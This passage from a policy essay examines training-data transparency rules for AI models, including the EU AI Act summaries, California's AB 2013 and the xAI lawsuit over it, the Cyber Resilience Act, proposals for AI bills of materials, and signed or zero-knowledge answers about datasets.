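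Complete documentation of M's dataset under the annex would cover most of the G7's elements for datasets. It could still be a forty-page PDF, because the annex doesn't require a machine-readable format, and Friedman and Leiserson note that the Act doesn't require an AIBOM. The annex also doesn't require a hash of the data, and it mentions signatures only on test reports. Providers have to show the documentation to the authorities but don't have to publish it.

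Nobody has to produce these documents yet. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the EU has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The national authorities that would read the documents are also behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the European Commission who their contact point was.

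### The public summary of training content

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Their makers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025.

M's developer probably doesn't have to provide a summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification took more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and M's fine-tuning took a tiny fraction of that. The maker of the existing model does have to provide a summary, which could at least narrow the largest known unknown in M's record.

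*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form with three sections: general information, data sources and data processing. The data sources section separates public datasets, private datasets, crawled data, user data, synthetic data and everything else.

The form is much less precise about amounts of data. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The largest dataset in the middle range can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own form, criticizes the Commission for choosing these ranges over exact figures.

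For crawled data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the template requires developers to list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies. The owner of a popular website could therefore search the list for its name, but the owner of a small one usually couldn't tell whether the developer had used their site, even if the form was filled in correctly.

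The duty began on 2 August 2025, but makers of models already on sale by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If they can't recover some of the information, the European Commission's *General FAQ* tells them to state and justify the gap in the summary. That is more than the G7 asks for in its dataset elements.

### What the large developers have published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on sale in the EU. It fills seven pages. Set against the G7's ten elements for datasets, it looks like this:

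| G7 element | What OpenAI gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Common Crawl, and no other dataset | Mostly absent |
| Description | Which groups of data are public and which private | General |
| Content | Text, images, audio and video, with broad subjects | General |
| Identifier | None, and no version of Common Crawl | Absent |
| Hash | None | Absent |
| Provenance | The kinds of source, the crawler's name, and three models that wrote synthetic data | Partly filled |
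| Statistical properties | More than 10 trillion tokens, more than 1 billion images | Vague |
| Sensitivity | A statement that filters reduce personal information | Vague |
| Dependency relationship | Common Crawl as a source, but no labelling or processing software | Mostly absent |
| Licence | A statement that partnerships exist, without partners or terms | Absent |

Some of the gaps come from the template, which has no field for a hash. But the template does ask for the most relevant domain names, and OpenAI lists only kinds of website, such as patent repositories and government resources. In its summary for Gemma 4, Google answers the same question with "publicly available websites across educational, government, legal, and research sectors". A website owner can't tell from either answer whether their site was used.

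OpenAI's answer to the licensing question is just as unhelpful to a news agency. It ticks "other" instead of "yes" or "no", and explains that its partnerships may include access to archives. The crawl dates are also odd, because they run from about March 2013 to May 2026, but the only crawler listed in the summary is GPTBot, which OpenAI announced in 2023. Somebody else, perhaps Common Crawl, presumably collected the earlier pages, but OpenAI doesn't state this in the summary.

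The entry for synthetic data is probably the most useful. It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as models that generated the data. A customer would want to know this because models can pass on traits through text unrelated to those traits. But the entry is imprecise, since GPT-5.6 comes in at least three variants (Luna, Terra and Sol), and OpenAI also used internal and third-party models that it doesn't name.

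A single summary may also cover several models. OpenAI's covers GPT-6 Astra and all its later releases, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the entire Gemini 3 Pro family. A shared summary is acceptable as a description of the design, but it can't serve as a bill of lots.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated the day the model was released and gives "not applicable" for the models that Claude Opus 5 depends on. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an evaluation by a research group at Trinity College Dublin, scores the summary's general information section at 48 out of 100 for clarity and 74 for completeness.

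The same group grades every summary it can find, for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. By early December AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them with grades:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | C+ | C |
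| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |

Pleias, a small French company, trains on public-domain and openly licensed text, so naming its sources is less risky. Still, the grades suggest that the form is not too much work for a company the size of Google.

The group also lists 46 models for which it found no summary, though they seem to need one. Four belong to IBM's Granite family, even though IBM has published machine-readable metadata about Granite 4.0 and its datasets. A developer that is unusually open about its data may still not publish a summary, or may publish it where researchers don't find it.

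### Enforcement so far

Most of the 80 summaries are recent. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five in January 2026. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, more than seven months after the model came out and three days before the Commission could start punishing violations on 2 August.

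Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including companies that had not published the training-data form (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that ignores the request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

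The AI Office has also opened a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, which M's developer could use to complain if the existing model's documentation is inadequate. An employee could use a separate whistleblower channel to report an undeclared folder of forum posts, and investigators might learn more from that report than from any hash.

The threat of fines seems to have led companies to publish summaries, but not to make them much more specific. The Commission has yet to show whether it will accept a list of website types where its template asks for domain names. Website owners would gain more if it made OpenAI and Google name the domains than if companies published another 20 summaries like the current ones.

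### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. A court's description of the law, quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data.

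Unlike the EU's summary requirement, this duty would apply to M if M is available to the public, because the law also covers fine-tuning that materially changes a system. The developer would have to mention the news articles but could do so in a page of prose, since the law doesn't prescribe a format or require delivery numbers, hashes or a signature.

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) calls the early disclosures vague. OpenAI's disclosure mentions publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A copyright holder can't tell from it whether OpenAI used a particular work.

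Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution by taking its property through the exposure of trade secrets, and the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. It also brings a claim under the Fourteenth Amendment.

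In early March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, the judge found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win; he didn't declare the law constitutional. xAI appealed, and the appeal was still pending when Orr wrote in late October.

California needs only a fairly modest justification if the appeals court treats the summary as plain facts about a product, but it has to show much more if the court treats the summary as a more protected kind of forced speech. Lawfare expects the court's choice of standard of review to affect other AI transparency laws. It would presumably matter even more for a compulsory AIBOM, which requires far more detail.

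xAI has meanwhile published EU summaries for two of its models, which the Dublin group grades C or C+. Anyone in California can read them. This doesn't refute the company's constitutional argument, but it does suggest that a general summary is something the company can live with.

### Rules for software and government purchasing

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to requiring a real bill of materials. Manufacturers of products with digital elements, from routers to accounting software, must draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. Most of the Act's duties start on 11 December 2027. The SBOM has to list at least the top-level components, and the manufacturer can keep it private unless an authority asks for it. For a product built on M, it would list the program that runs the model. It wouldn't have to list the news articles, because they aren't part of the software the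 customer receives.

The US government has loosened its rules for software suppliers. From 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, required agencies to collect a signed statement about secure development from each supplier. In January 2026 it withdrew that requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for, which can include an SBOM. For language models, OMB told agencies in a December 2025 memo to request documents such as a model card or a data card. Neither policy requires an AIBOM. In June 2026, Friedman and Leiserson still described such a requirement as a goal, although they knew of major contractors that said they were already keeping AIBOMs internally, possibly in anticipation of one.

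| Rule | Who sees the answer | What it asks about training data |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV | Authorities | Description, provenance, selection, labelling, cleaning |
| AI Act, public summary | Everyone | Kinds of source, size bands, main domains |
| AB 2013 | Everyone | High-level summary of twelve topics |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Authorities, on request | Nothing specific |
| US federal purchasing | The buying agency | Possibly a data card |

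None of the five requires a hash of the data. A customer who wants a verifiable record of M therefore has to negotiate for one.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

xAI argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Its opponents at CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* reply that the company is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This is a little unfair, because a collection can be a trade secret even if every item in it is public. Choosing and filtering the items costs money, and a competitor who had the full list would save that money.

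The case for secrecy is much stronger for some parts of a record than for others. The proportions of the data mixture and the settings of the quality filter are the sort of thing a rival would copy. The name of a news agency that supplied data is less sensitive, and agencies often announce their licensing deals themselves. A completed EU summary would probably give a rival little to copy, because its size bands are so wide. Yet Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complains that major developers released new models without meeting even this reduced standard.

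Legal exposure is probably the bigger worry. Orr observes that copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to be vague, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement shows how much such a lawsuit can cost. For the public, this is a poor reason for secrecy, because secrecy keeps evidence from people who may have a claim. Developers have a fair point, though, that a detailed list would also attract weak claims, which cost money to defend against.

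The security argument for secrecy is that an attacker could use a list of crawled domains to choose which websites to buy or edit. Work by Carlini and colleagues on expired domains shows that this is a real risk if the developer will crawl the same sites again. It is a weak reason to withhold the list for a crawl that is already finished and hashed. A list of suppliers could also help an attacker infiltrate one of them.

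The cost of disclosure depends mainly on standardisation. If ten customers ask for ten different records, the developer has to prepare the same information ten times, and Friedman and Leiserson expect suppliers to fight such requirements altogether. A single record costs less to produce, especially if the developer's pipeline writes it automatically.

On the other side, Friedman and Leiserson argue that buyers who can't tell well-sourced data from badly sourced data won't pay extra for good sourcing, so suppliers have little reason to take care. The Knight Institute argues more broadly in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, that a few large companies control what the public can learn about systems that shape what people read, and that users need this information as citizens as well as consumers.

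Some critics want a different kind of openness. Orr argues that even a detailed list of sources shows little about why a developer chose them, how its crawler decides which pages to fetch first, or who could have objected. He is right that a list isn't enough to judge whether a dataset treats people fairly. But the agency lacks the list it needs for a recall. With that list, it could find its withdrawn articles without knowing why a developer chose them.

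### Know your components first

Friedman and Leiserson propose that buyers and governments first require a supplier to know what is in its AI systems, keep an inventory, and record what it doesn't know. The supplier could keep the inventory private, but would have to use it to respond when somebody discovers a new risk and to answer questions about particular components or sources.

The payment card industry's security standard already requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and the third-party components in it, but doesn't prescribe how. US government contractors already must certify that they don't use hardware components from three specific Chinese companies. In a draft contract clause, Friedman and Leiserson ask for an inventory of software, models and datasets that is good enough for a "timely assessment" of a newly discovered problem.

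In parallel, a working group of developers, buyers, researchers and officials would agree on the minimum contents of an AIBOM. Under the model law, an official would have 540 days to finish the list, and contracts would have to require an AIBOM within another 180 days. The first compulsory records would therefore appear about two years after the law passed.

They want both tracks at once because each has its own way of failing:

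- A working group without any prospect of a requirement could drag on for years and lose the people it needs, who would see it as an academic exercise.
- A requirement to deliver AIBOMs before anyone has agreed on the contents would produce incompatible records and turn the industry against the idea.
- A requirement only to keep an internal inventory would leave buyers dependent on the supplier's word that the inventory exists and is adequate. They would also have to ask each supplier again whenever a new threat appeared.

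The last of these seems the most likely, because it is the easiest to put in a contract. Friedman and Leiserson point out that contract law and penalties for false claims offer some protection if the requirement is clear. The buyer would be better off receiving an actual AIBOM. A program can immediately check that the document exists and has the right form, and if the buyer later finds a component that isn't listed, the omission may itself be a breach of contract.

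Even so, the inventory is the right place to start, because M's developer can't publish, sign or prove anything about delivery 118 unless someone has recorded that the delivery went into M.

### Showing the record only to a regulator

A developer that won't publish its record may still be willing to show it to an official. Makers of general-purpose models already have to keep documentation for the EU's AI Office that covers the type and provenance of their training data. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the Office's powers to demand documents, run its own model evaluations and request corrections. Hungary has also proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

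The customer then has to trust the regulator to read the file, understand it and report any problems. If the regulator reports nothing, the customer can't tell whether it found no problems or never opened the file. Martino Lena also warns that the Office partly relies on the companies' own criteria for what counts as safe or compliant. The developer has to trust the regulator to keep the file secure, and a server with the supplier lists of 30 AI companies would be an attractive target for hackers.

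A private auditor can replace the regulator and may have more time for each company. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, so the customer should ask who else can see the findings and whether the developer can block their publication.

Developers could improve either arrangement with little effort by publishing a salted hash of the confidential record when they release a model. The hash reveals nothing about the record, but if the agency sues two years later, the court can use it to check that the record hasn't changed since the release.

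### Signed answers to single questions

The developer can answer a question about the record and sign the answer, instead of handing the record over. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company that wants to avoid data collected outside any data protection regime. The company can ask for a statement that the dataset contains no such data, or for a certificate from somebody who has checked, and doesn't need a list of sources.

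The news agency might ask whether M learned from delivery 117. The developer can sign a statement that it did not use the delivery in fine-tuning, but it can't say whether the existing model was trained on it, because that model's training data are undisclosed. The agency should also specify whether "used" includes the comparison in the deduplication step.

If a competitor is allowed to ask about a thousand suppliers, one at a time, it will soon have the whole list. The developer could reasonably limit questions to people with a stake in the answer. The agency could then ask about its own articles, and a customer could ask about licences or personal data.

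The person asking has to trust the developer's honesty and its records. If the answer turns out to be false, the signature is evidence that the developer gave it.

### Proofs that reveal one property

A proof can remove the need to trust the developer for part of the answer. If the developer has published the root of a hash tree over M's dataset, it can use a zero-knowledge proof or a program in a protected processor to show that the committed records have a certain property, without revealing the records. For example, the developer could prove that none of them matches the hashes of the 300 freelance articles.

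A program must be able to compute the property being proved. It can check "no record matches this list" but not "we obtained every record lawfully". A proof that no record has the label "medical" is only as reliable as the person or program that assigned the labels.

The customer still has to trust the experts who checked the proof program and, if a protected processor is used, the company that made the chip. The proof also covers only the records in the tree, so the customer needs separate evidence that M was trained on no other records. Producing that evidence takes the most resources.

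For M, the agency could probably settle for a signed answer and a contractual right to send in an auditor if it finds signs that the answer is false. A proof about the 300 articles would be a sensible addition, since both sides already have the hashes. A regulator's access matters more for the existing model, whose maker has no contract with the agency and no commercial reason to answer its questions.
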